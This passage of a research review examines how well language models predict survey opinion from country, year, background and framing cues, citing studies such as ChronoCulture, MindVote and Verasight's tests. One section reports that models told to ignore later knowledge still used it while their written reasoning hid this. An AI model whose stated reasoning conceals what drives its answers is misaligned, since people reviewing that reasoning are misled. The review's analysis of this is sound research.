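Naming a country could also produce a stereotype. Daryani and colleagues cite early work, including *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which found that models' answers often resembled opinion in the United States and in English-speaking and Protestant European populations. If a model has much less information about other places, naming one of them might produce only a caricature.

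Caricatures would normally exaggerate the differences between countries. To check for this, Daryani and colleagues divided the spread of the models' country positions by the spread in the survey, so that a ratio above 1 means exaggeration. The prompts that named only a country gave eight ratios, one for each of four models on each of two axes. None was significantly above 1, and three were significantly below it (0.65 and 0.89 for Claude and 0.77 for Qwen), so if anything, these two models made countries look too similar.

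The models were still inaccurate for some countries. Averaged over the four models, the error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five least accurate countries were in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the models also placed countries too far toward self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units on average.

These checks only test national averages, so they can't rule out every kind of stereotype. A model could put Iran in the right place on the map while making Iranians seem more alike than they are. Because the map has only two axes, a rough impression of how religious a country is may also be enough to place it fairly accurately.

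*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test by scoring full response distributions on 408 questions from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in 72 countries. It measures error as Wasserstein distance, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On questions where opinion had hardly changed between two surveys, a prompt that named the country but no year produced a distribution within 0.10 of both surveys in 64 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. An even split across the answer options came that close in 8 to 11% of cases.

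The figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers left out the quarter of question-and-country combinations on which each model's undated answers were furthest from any survey. Even so, the models seem to have stored a fair amount of information about the range of opinion within countries as well as the average.

### Adding the year of the latest survey

When the prompt already named the country, adding the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 for every model. Daryani and colleagues note that this small effect is partly expected, since a prompt with no year already suggests the present. Adding the year would have made more difference if the undated answers had been out of date.

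To see whether the models' undated answers reflected older opinion, the researchers looked for the survey that best matched each one, leaving out four countries where opinion had barely changed. On average, the best match was older than the latest survey by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. Naming the latest year in the prompt did not close this gap.

These lags probably overstate how outdated the models' answers are. The best match can be older than the latest survey but never newer, so random error always produces a lag. In Argentina, which had surveys in 1999, 2006, 2013 and 2017, picking one at random would give an average lag of just over eight years. Across the 36 countries, a random pick would be the latest survey about 30% of the time. Claude's answers best matched the latest survey in 36% of countries, GPT's in 42%, and the other two models' in 56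 to 58%.

*ChronoCulture* reports a similar result. When the prompt named no year, the answers of its six models were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48% of cases. Saha and colleagues compared one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, with random choice. It matched the newer of two surveys 54.6% of the time (50% by chance), and the newest of three or more 36.3% of the time (30.9% by chance).

Undated answers therefore seem to lean slightly toward recent opinion, though with a lot of error. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) suggests that such a lean could arise because present-day people rate models' answers during training and because the internet contains more text from recent years than from earlier ones.

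### Asking about an older year

An older year is a better test of a time cue, because the answer a model gives without a date is less likely to be right already. *ChronoCulture* contains 10,360 pairs of surveys in which people in the same country answered the same question in an older and a newer year. For example, the share of people in France who strongly agreed that we worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 16.5% in 2010 to 3.0% in 2020.

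For each pair, the researchers asked for the older distribution, the newer one and one with no year given. They define the benefit of naming year $t$ as the resulting reduction in error:

$$b_t = W(P_{\text{undated}}, G_t) - W(P_t, G_t)$$

Here $W$ is the scaled Wasserstein distance, $G_t$ is the survey's distribution for year $t$, $P_t$ is the prediction with that year in the prompt, and $P_{\text{undated}}$ is the prediction with no year in the prompt. If the distance to the 2010 survey is 0.12 for the undated prediction and 0.09 for the dated one, the benefit is 0.03. A negative benefit means naming the year made the prediction worse.

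Naming a year in the prompt improved predictions for 20 to 44% of the questions and worsened them for 25 to 44%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt named the older or newer year. In 11 to 54% of cases, the prediction was identical with and without the year.

The benefit differed between questions on which opinion had changed a lot and those on which it hadn't, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the range across the six models, with the benefit in hundredths. The last two columns show how often the predictions for both years were within 0.10 of the surveys, first with the years named and then with the undated prediction used for both years.

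| Change in opinion between the surveys | Benefit, older year | Benefit, newer year | Both accurate, years named | Both accurate, undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | −1.0 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | −1.2 to −0.3 | −0.8 to −0.2 | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | −0.5 to +0.8 | −1.0 to 0.0 | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| 0.20 or more | +3.0 to +4.6 | −0.5 to +0.3 | 10–20% | 0% |

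When opinion had changed by 0.20 or more, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 on average and helped about two to three times as often as it hurt. This is some evidence that the models store information about past opinion and that a date can elicit it. But opinion had changed this much in fewer than 4% of the pairs. In nearly four-fifths of the pairs, it had changed by less than 0.10, and the predictions were more accurate when the prompt named no year.

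The figure in the bottom row has to be zero, because no single prediction can be within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart. The 10 to 20% next to it is more informative, because it shows how rarely the models got both years right even with the dates in the prompt.

The main problem was that the predictions for the two years were too similar. In 80 to 87% of the pairs where opinion had changed by more than 0.03, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15% of these pairs. Where opinion had changed most and the two predictions differed at all, the predicted change was typically 26 to 40% of the real one.

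Sometimes the models also predicted changes that had not happened. On questions where opinion had stayed almost the same, the models made noticeably different predictions for the two dates in 30 to 36% of cases. A different answer for a different year is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the model has information about that year.

Daryani and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they asked models about every survey year in their 40 countries. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the shifts the models predicted were 45 to 68% as large as the real ones. The models usually got the overall direction right, but that isn't a demanding test. Most of the countries had moved toward secular values and self-expression, so a model could do well by making every country's population more traditional in earlier years.

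To separate this general trend from knowledge of each country, the researchers compared the predicted and real changes over each period, then shuffled the periods and compared again. If a model has information about when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It did for Gemini and, narrowly, for Claude, but made no significant difference for GPT or Qwen. For those two, naming the year may mostly shift answers toward older or newer values in general, which is closer to steering.

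Countries that changed direction were even harder to predict. Six countries in the sample had clearly done so, which gave 24 combinations of country and model. In only four did the predictions turn sharply at the right time and move at least half as far as the real figures.

### Democracy and family life

How well the models tracked change also depended on the subject. For WVS questions on democracy and political engagement, their predictions were accurate for both years in 71% of cases when opinion was stable, but in 17% when it had changed by 0.10 or more. For ISSP questions on family life, the figure after changes of that size was 40%, even though those changes were larger than for any other ISSP topic.

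The topics differed more in how often the predictions moved in the right direction. The predictions did so for 94% of the larger changes on family questions, but for only 45 to 52% of those on democracy, social inequality and work, which is about the rate expected by chance.

One possible reason is that attitudes to family life have moved the same way in many countries, so a general trend is enough to predict them. Views on government can depend more on events in one country. For example, the share of people in Bangladesh who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. Assuming that societies become more liberal would lead to the opposite prediction.

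Naming the older year reduced the error by 0.044 on average for the larger changes in family questions, but increased it by 0.010 for social inequality. Government spending seems closer to social inequality. Accuracy on the role of government, the closest ISSP topic, was 22% for both years after larger changes. Adding a year to a spending question will therefore probably help less than the family results suggest.

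On stable WVS questions, the models were 71 to 73% accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where opinion had changed more, accuracy fell to 35% for Western countries and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. A model can thus estimate national opinion well when the prompt names a country, but fail to adjust its estimate when the prompt names another year.

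### Which year a model treats as the present

A model's own sense of the date could affect how it responds to a year in the prompt. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this sense in two ways. They asked the model what year it is, and they checked which verb tense it used to continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". The model's implied current year is the earliest year for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was".

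For 13 models without chat training, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of their training data. The year a model states when asked is less stable at this stage, but it stabilizes during later training on instructions and answers.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt stating the current year, and repeated this for every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model specially trained on such sentences stated the given year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-27B did best, always stating the right year and matching it in verb tense 53.3% of the time.

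A model can therefore repeat a date from the prompt without treating it as the present. This may be one reason dated survey predictions stay so close to undated ones, but the evidence is indirect. To predict opinion in 2005, a model must link that year to what people thought then, and choosing between "was" and "will" doesn't test that link.

### Training on dated surveys

Researchers can train a model on survey answers from many years instead of relying on a date in the prompt. Kim and Lee did this with GSS answers from 1972 to 2021, covering 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions. In their system, the language model Alpaca-7B only turns the text of each question into numbers, and its weights stay fixed. Each respondent and each survey year has its own set of 50 numbers, which start out random and are adjusted during training to fit the recorded answers.

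To test the system, they hid all the answers to some questions in some years and had it predict what each respondent had said. The score is the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen person who agreed as more likely to agree than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The system scored 0.862, compared with 0.807 for a standard method that fills gaps from patterns in other answers. Its score fell slightly, to 0.842, when the hidden year came before every year in which the training data included that question.

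A system can predict answers from a year in which nobody asked the question because it has direct evidence from that year, namely the same respondents' answers to other questions. The language model never processes the year, so the result doesn't show that the model had stored anything about opinion at the time.

The year also contributed little. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers for the survey years, the score fell only from 0.857 to 0.849. Shuffling those for the respondents reduced it to 0.720, and shuffling those for the questions reduced it to 0.509. The small drop for years probably understates how much time matters, because a respondent's numbers reflect answers given in a particular year and so already contain some information about it.

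### Keeping later events out

Naming a past year in a prompt may also fail to keep the model's knowledge of later events from affecting its prediction. Someone answering a survey about health spending in 2019 had not lived through the COVID-19 pandemic, but the training text of current models contains a great deal about it. The available tests of this problem use facts and forecasting questions rather than surveys.

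In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted three models to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed since then, but only about 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For instance, a model given a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

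Survey questions are more like the indirect cases. A question about health spending doesn't mention the pandemic, but the pandemic may have changed how people answer it.

Models trained to reason before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70 to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48 to 53%, compared with 13 to 20% for two models without such training. But telling a model without this training to reason can make it do worse. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used questions from the same collection with a stricter score. GPT-4o was right 50.5% of the time when it answered directly and only 25.1% when told to think step by step. They suspect that the reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

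A more specific instruction worked better. Asai and colleagues had the model restate the cutoff date and then recall relevant facts from before it, with their years. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy, but only to 66.4%. In another test, where Llama-3.3-70B had to deny that historical events after the cutoff had happened, the same method raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%.

The closest parallel to survey prediction is a test on forecasting questions by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Nine models gave probabilities for 477 yes-or-no questions, such as the outcome of an election, and were supposed to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. The error for each forecast was the Brier score:

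$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because political events get more coverage, so the training data contains more about them.

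The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended to about the end of that year, had an average error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had an average error of 0.204. On questions neither model could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

With the cutoff instruction in place, more than 98% of the models' written reasoning did not mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. Reading the reasoning would therefore not have revealed the problem.

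For surveys, this means that a prediction for a past year may be accurate partly because of knowledge that nobody had at the time. That knowledge could also make a prediction less accurate by pulling it toward later opinion. This might help explain why *ChronoCulture*'s predictions for older years so often resembled the newer survey, though the study didn't test it.

### The year and country in the American cue

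These results suggest that "in 2022" may have contributed little to Zhao and colleagues' cue. The survey was recent when Meta trained Llama 3.1-8B, the model they tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured an implied current year of exactly 2022 for the version of that model without chat training. The most closely related model in *ChronoCulture* is Llama-3.3-70B, and naming the newer year helped it with 33% of questions and hurt with 41%.

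The words "the United States" may not have added much either. In Daryani and colleagues' study, three of the four models' answers for an unnamed population were already close to their answers for Americans. Naming the United States moved their answers by only 0.08 to 0.11 units, whereas naming a country moved them by about 0.5 on average. Most of the benefit of naming a country comes from countries that differ from the model's default.

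If so, the gain in the spending test would have to come mainly from the reference to policies, the subject area or the extra wording itself. But the comparison is loose because the larger studies scored predictions for whole populations, while Zhao and colleagues counted correct answers for individuals. A date might also change how a model uses a respondent's profile.

Naming the year in a cue would probably matter more for an older survey. Far fewer GSS respondents wanted more spending on Social Security in 1993 than in 2022, so a model that gave nearly the same answer for both years would miss most of that change.

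## Adding topical and policy background

If the country and the year contributed little to the American spending cue, the reference to environmental policies may have mattered more. Most later studies of such background use much longer texts, from a sentence about the topic to a summary of the news. For example, *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) describes an election simulation that accounted for the candidates' policy agendas and backgrounds, so that predictions could adapt as politics changed.

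Longer background usually names the setting and also supplies facts. Researchers use "context" for both facts about a topic and facts about the people answering. Many of the largest gains come from facts about the people.

### Polls on Reddit and Weibo

*MindVote*, the collection of social media polls mentioned earlier, is the broadest test of written background. It started with 7,648 polls from 2019 to 2025 and kept the 1,959 that had more than 100 votes and answer options with a natural order. It then added a machine translation of each poll, from English to Chinese or the reverse, for a total of 3,918.

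Annotators wrote three layers of background by hand. For a poll about whether people feel threatened by AI replacing their jobs, the platform layer describes Reddit's users as generally interested in technology, 58% American and 46% college-educated. The topical layer gives the shares of organisations (78%) and Americans (55%) that use AI. The temporal layer is the line about layoffs and job insecurity quoted earlier.

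Fifteen models reasoned step by step and then predicted the percentage of votes for each option. The main score is 1 minus a scaled Wasserstein distance, so higher is better. An even split among the options scores 0.701, and a random sample of the poll's own voters scores 0.972. With all three layers in the prompt, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.892.

The researchers then removed one layer at a time, and finally all three. The table shows how far the score fell, in per cent.

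| Models | No platform layer | No topical layer | No temporal layer | No background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.11 | 3.25 | 1.17 | 4.84 |
| Seven open models | 5.07 | 4.62 | 1.30 | 6.06 |
| Three models trained on surveys | 6.88 | 6.40 | 2.31 | 7.24 |
| All fifteen | 5.12 | 4.52 | 1.46 | 5.91 |

The background clearly helped, since every model did worse without it. But with no background, the models still kept roughly 60% of their average advantage over an even split. The paper makes this comparison only for the Wasserstein score. For the other measures, such as how often a model picked the winning option, it gives results only with full background.

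Removing all three layers lowered performance by 5.9%, compared with the roughly 11% expected if each layer had contributed separately. Removing only the platform layer lowered it almost as much. Without that layer, the topical and temporal layers together added less than one percentage point on average, and GPT-4o did slightly better with no background than with those two layers. Facts about a topic may be of little use to the model without a description of who is voting. The missing section may instead have disrupted the prompt, a possibility the researchers did not test.

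The platform layer describes the voters, so it is closer to a respondent profile than to a contextual cue. Its effect resembles that of naming a country, which also specifies whose opinions the model should predict.

The model still has to infer a lot from such a description. The researchers used a language model to classify the large errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the fifteen models, and it attributed 42.5% of them to misapplied knowledge of the platform. In one poll about paid subscriptions to influencers on TikTok, Claude's prediction leaned heavily toward "worth it", but most Reddit users thought the opposite. Knowing how many of the users went to college would not have corrected this error.

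### Whether the background gives away the result

The polls already had votes when the annotators worked on them. The description of the annotators' work doesn't mention hiding the results from them, and people had inspected the voting patterns during an earlier quality check.

The annotator's choice of events could therefore reveal the outcome. A wave of layoffs would be an obvious event to mention if most voters felt very threatened by AI, but if most felt safe, the annotator might instead have mentioned companies hiring people to work with AI.

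This probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The temporal layer could most easily give away a result, and it made the smallest difference. General notes about a platform's users can hardly reveal the outcome of a particular poll. The topical layer is harder to judge because the researchers say it covers how people on the platform discuss the subject, which can come close to describing their opinions. Giving annotators only the question and its date could have avoided the problem.

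The version of *MindVote* published at an AI conference in 2026 leaves out the temporal layer. Its main scores are identical to those in the earlier version, even though removing that layer had lowered every model's score, so the published scores probably still come from prompts that included it.

### Worked examples and survey training

The researchers also compared adding background with giving the models one to four worked examples. The background usually helped more, and the open models did worse on average with four examples than with three. According to the published version, however, the examples contained predictions and reasoning from Claude 3.7 rather than real poll results. The comparison therefore shows little about examples with real answers, because it tested facts that people had looked up against another model's guesses.

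Three of the fifteen models had extra training on the survey results collected by Suh and colleagues. They did worse than the ordinary chat versions of the same models, even with full background:

| Model | Chat version | Trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

The researchers conclude that survey training makes models worse at using social context. Their comparison can't establish that, because the survey-trained models started from models without chat training. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a completed data template, which suits a model that has learned to follow instructions. Comparing each survey-trained model with the model it started from would have isolated the effect of survey training.

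The same kind of training works well on surveys themselves. Suh and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to population groups, topics and survey rounds that were not in the training data, and to other families of surveys. Training on surveys may not transfer well to social media polls with long notes attached.

### Opinions about facial recognition

In *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, Ma (2025) found that context had a much larger effect when models predicted individuals' opinions. The study used a survey about facial recognition technology of 6,076 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 predicted each person's acceptance of the technology in general, in public and in the private sphere, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept).

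Ma reports the mean absolute error, which is the average number of scale points between a prediction and the real answer, and a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of people who answered $i$ when the model predicted $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the predictions were unrelated to the answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and predicting the same answer for everybody gives 0, however popular that answer is.

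| Information in the prompt | Mean absolute error | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.90 to 1.73 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Context only | 0.75 to 1.12 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Both | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

The ranges cover the three models and three questions. Given only demographics, the models could hardly tell supporters from opponents. Adding context helped them do this even where it barely reduced the average error. For GPT-4o's predictions of general acceptance, the error fell only from 0.90 to 0.85, but agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.42.

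However, the context was the respondent's own experiences and opinions. Each prompt covered how often the person used facial recognition, what consequences they expected from it, where they thought it would be useful and how reliable they considered it. One line in the printed example reads "You think that facial recognition technology is more reliable than other identification methods." Someone who believes the technology is efficient, useful and reliable will probably accept it.

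This is information about the respondent, which supplies much of the answer. It shows that models can draw sensible conclusions from related opinions, but it doesn't show that background about facial recognition or its regulation would help.

The demographic prompt was also a weak baseline. Ma's list of variables includes age, gender, income, education, ethnic group and rural or urban residence, but not country. The printed example refers only to "your country". If acceptance differed between China and Germany, the models had no direct way to account for that, and naming the country might have closed part of the gap.

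### When more information made predictions worse

*The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) describes the polling firm Verasight's own test of richer prompts. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the full prompt.

The firm started with profiles of 1,500 respondents to one of its surveys and had GPT-4o answer as each of them. It then told the model to reason step by step and added official records of whether each person had voted in 2024. Next, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The last version also included each person's opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs.

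That last version came within one percentage point of the survey on how people planned to vote in the 2026 congressional elections, but it was the least accurate of the four on Trump's approval rating, where the simplest prompt did best. On a third question, about whether to deport undocumented immigrants or give them legal status, the error was 11.3 points. A different version did best on each of the three questions.

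It seems odd that knowing a person's opinion of Trump's tariffs would make approval of Trump harder to predict. Morris and colleagues report that the extra opinions improved the model's agreement with individual respondents but not its totals, probably because it misallocated undecided people. As in the facial recognition study, the added information described the respondents rather than the policy.

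The test also added the reasoning instruction and the voting records in the same step, so their effects can't be separated. Still, a researcher who had checked the richest prompt only against voting intentions would have chosen the worst version for presidential approval.

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gains from respondent information, and occasional losses. The study used nine open models to predict whether 5,775 users of a debate website would agree with various statements. It scored the predictions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement. Random guessing scores about 50% when the two are equally common.

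| Information about the user | Average of nine models | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 47.2% |
| Demographics | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Both | 57.8% | 53.6% |

Adding earlier opinions to the demographics barely improved the predictions of Llama 3.1-8B, the model in the spending test. In several subject areas, adding a second kind of information made the nine models less accurate on average.

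### News from after the training data ends

When an event happens after a model's training data ends, the model's weights can't contain people's reactions to it. News in the prompt has to supply the missing information, though the model may still use what it learned about similar events.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report the most direct test, again by Verasight. The firm built 1,000 simulated Americans from census records and assigned each of them political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 real interviews. GPT-5.4 then predicted how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 political questions.

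The firm also added current news and an estimate of national opinion to the prompts. This "significantly backfired on most questions", though the report doesn't give the size of the effect in points. According to Morris and colleagues, the model treated both additions as instructions for how every simulated person should answer. The predictions moved toward the national estimate, and the differences between simulated people shrank.

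A national estimate did help when the firm applied it outside the individual prompts. It asked the model to research a topic and estimate the national result directly. Then it shifted everyone's probabilities by the same amount in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'} = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + \delta$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability that person $i$ gives a certain answer, and $p_i'$ is the adjusted one. The firm chose $\delta$ so that the new average was halfway between the old average and the national estimate.

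Suppose a model gives one person a 90% chance of supporting a policy and another a 30% chance, while the national estimate is 40%.

| Method | Person A | Person B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Same shift in log-odds | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Both copy the national estimate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The shift corrects the average and keeps the predictions for the two people far apart. If the model instead copies the estimate for both of them, the average may be right, but the predictions no longer indicate who supports the policy.

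The adjustment was especially useful on difficult questions about recent events. But research on such a question could turn up published polls on the same subject, and some of the improvement might come from those polls. They would not be available for a question nobody had asked before.

News can also push a simulated population too far in one direction. In *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025), Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B to simulate about 2,000 Americans and track their opinions of China from 2005 to 2025. For each year, the simulated people chose articles by headline from a collection of more than 100,000, read them and updated their views.

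With the original articles, the simulated Americans became far more negative about China than real Americans in Pew Research Center surveys. Rewriting the articles in neutral language helped only modestly, so slanted wording was not the main cause. Having another model criticise each article first helped most. The simulated Americans may have been too negative partly because they all read and reflected on such articles every year, whereas real people may read little about China in a given year and don't change their minds with each article.

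Much of this news came from before the models' training data ended, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of new events. But it shows that accurate reports about a subject can make opinion forecasts worse. A model needs to estimate how many people noticed the news and how much they cared, and the articles rarely include this information.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on a global climate survey published in February 2024. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have memorised the published results, while the other three models' data extended past the publication date. The researchers also removed or altered the information in the prompts to see whether the predictions depended on it. Together, these checks help to separate recall of the survey results from inference, which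 comparing predictions with and without background cannot do on its own.

### Which questions benefit

Verasight's 16 questions give some idea of where a model needs help. The errors below are average differences in percentage points across the answer options, for simulated people with detailed profiles.

| Question | Error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
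| Whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| Government health insurance for all | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

For the first two questions, the errors are close to those of a real poll of 1,000 people. Party loyalty largely determines the answers, and the training data contains thousands of similar polls, so extra background adds little. Individual contests are harder to predict. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

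The Venezuela question is an example of background that didn't help enough. The strike happened after GPT-5.4's training data ended, but the question included the main facts: US forces had carried out airstrikes and captured the president, and Congress had not authorised the action. The model still had no measure of how closely Americans had followed the story, and a longer summary of the same events would not have provided one.

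The wording of the Iran question also gave the model information about a military operation, but the error was much smaller. Opinions about a president's war spending probably follow party lines more closely than awareness of a news story does. Background on a new event may therefore be enough when the model can connect it to a familiar political division.

Malone and colleagues found that demographics helped most in predicting beliefs about politics, religion and society, while a person's earlier opinions helped more for sports, entertainment, travel and cars. General background on cars can't show which drivers prefer which car. In Verasight's test of 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 points, even with profiles of real respondents.

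The Pew Research Center also found that detailed profiles were not enough. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues report that simulated respondents represented public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), finds that they exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost unanimous. Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans instead gave answers that were too close to an even split. A summary that pulls everyone toward the national average might reduce the exaggeration in Pew's simulation but would worsen Verasight's error.

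Among Verasight's questions, the one about tax cuts and social spending is the closest to the GSS spending items. It describes a Republican budget proposal in some detail, including permanent tax cuts, more military spending and large cuts to social programmes. The prediction was still off by 11 points. Facts about a policy don't show how people weigh its drawbacks against its benefits, and a short reference to "environmental policies" contains fewer such facts.

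## When domain framing steers the answer

Domain framing means presenting a question as belonging to one subject area, which emphasizes some considerations and leaves out others. A ban on new petrol cars can accurately be described as a question about climate, factory jobs, the cost of getting to work or air quality in cities. People may answer differently depending on which one of these descriptions they hear.

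A contextual cue can frame a question in the same way. The concern about this rests on three claims:

1. A cue changes the predicted response distribution.
2. It does so by bringing forward considerations that the surveyed people did not have in front of them.
3. Without survey data, nobody can tell whether the change is an improvement.

If all three are true, the prediction partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the cue, even though readers will take it for public opinion.

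### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

One of the largest framing effects measured in people involves a question from Zhao and colleagues' cue test. Since 1984, the GSS has randomly divided its respondents into groups that hear different names for the same areas of spending, such as "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. The share who said the country was spending too little was 43.7 percentage points lower among people who heard "welfare". The gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey year.

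AP-NORC (2020) gives the full distributions for 2014:

| Wording | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | 62% | 24% | 12% |
| Welfare | 19% | 29% | 49% |

The total variation between the two rows is 0.43, so a model that perfectly predicted the answers about assistance to the poor would have an error of 0.43 if the survey had used the word "welfare". Predicting an even split among the three options would do better, with an error of about 0.19.

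The effect varies a lot between topics. "Solving the problems of the big cities" got 26.3 points more support than "assistance to big cities", but "improving and protecting the environment" got 1.3 points less than "the environment", a difference too small to matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues used all three of these subjects in their cue test, along with a fourth, Social Security, which has only one wording.

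In the environmental case, adding words about improvement and protection hardly changed people's answers, so a model whose answers shift a lot after a phrase about environmental policies may be reacting in a way people would not. However, the two phrases differ, and nobody seems to have tested Zhao and colleagues' exact cue on people.

In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith looked for the cause of the welfare gap. Racial attitudes predicted answers to both wordings about equally well, which ruled out the explanation that the gap arose because Americans associated welfare with racial minorities.

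Opinions about taxes were a better clue. In the 1984 survey, people who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose spending on welfare, but they were slightly more likely than others to support assistance to the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of cost, waste and bureaucracy. The evidence is indirect, since the survey had no questions about waste. The link between taxes and welfare appeared in four of six surveys, but not in 1985.

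### How people arrive at an answer

The survey researchers Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering an opinion question into four steps: understanding it, retrieving relevant beliefs, forming a judgement and choosing a response. The word "welfare" probably affects the second step most, by changing which beliefs come to mind. In the early 1990s, the political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that on most issues, most people have a mix of considerations, some of them conflicting, rather than a finished opinion, and that they answer from the ones that happen to be on their mind.

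A simple version of this idea gives the chance that a person favours more spending:

$$P(\text{favour}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is how readily consideration $i$ comes to mind, and $F$ is the set of considerations in favour of spending.

Suppose someone believes that poor families need help, that taxes are too high and that government programmes waste money. If the question mentions "the poor", the weights on these beliefs might be 4, 1 and 1, and the chance of favouring more spending is 4/6, or 67%. If it mentions "welfare", the weights on the same beliefs might be 2, 2 and 2, and the chance falls to 2/6, or 33%.

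If this account is correct, a prediction can only be right or wrong about how people answer a particular question in a particular setting, and neither wording reveals a truer opinion than the other.

### Can a cue restore missing context?

This account also supports an objection to the concern about cues. People always answer questions in some context, whereas a model may get only the bare question. Adding context could therefore make the model's situation more like the respondents'.

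In *Putting Things in Context* (2022), Chung, Trollip and colleagues at the polling firm HarrisX show how much background information can affect people's answers. HarrisX asked each of 12,053 American adults about one of four fairly unfamiliar topics, giving them either no background or neutral, favourable or unfavourable background. The table shows the percentage who expressed support.

| Topic | No background | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
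|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 45 | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 41 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Regulation of blockchain technology | 28 | 41 | 40 | 37 |
| Plant-based meat | 32 | 35 | 33 | 29 |

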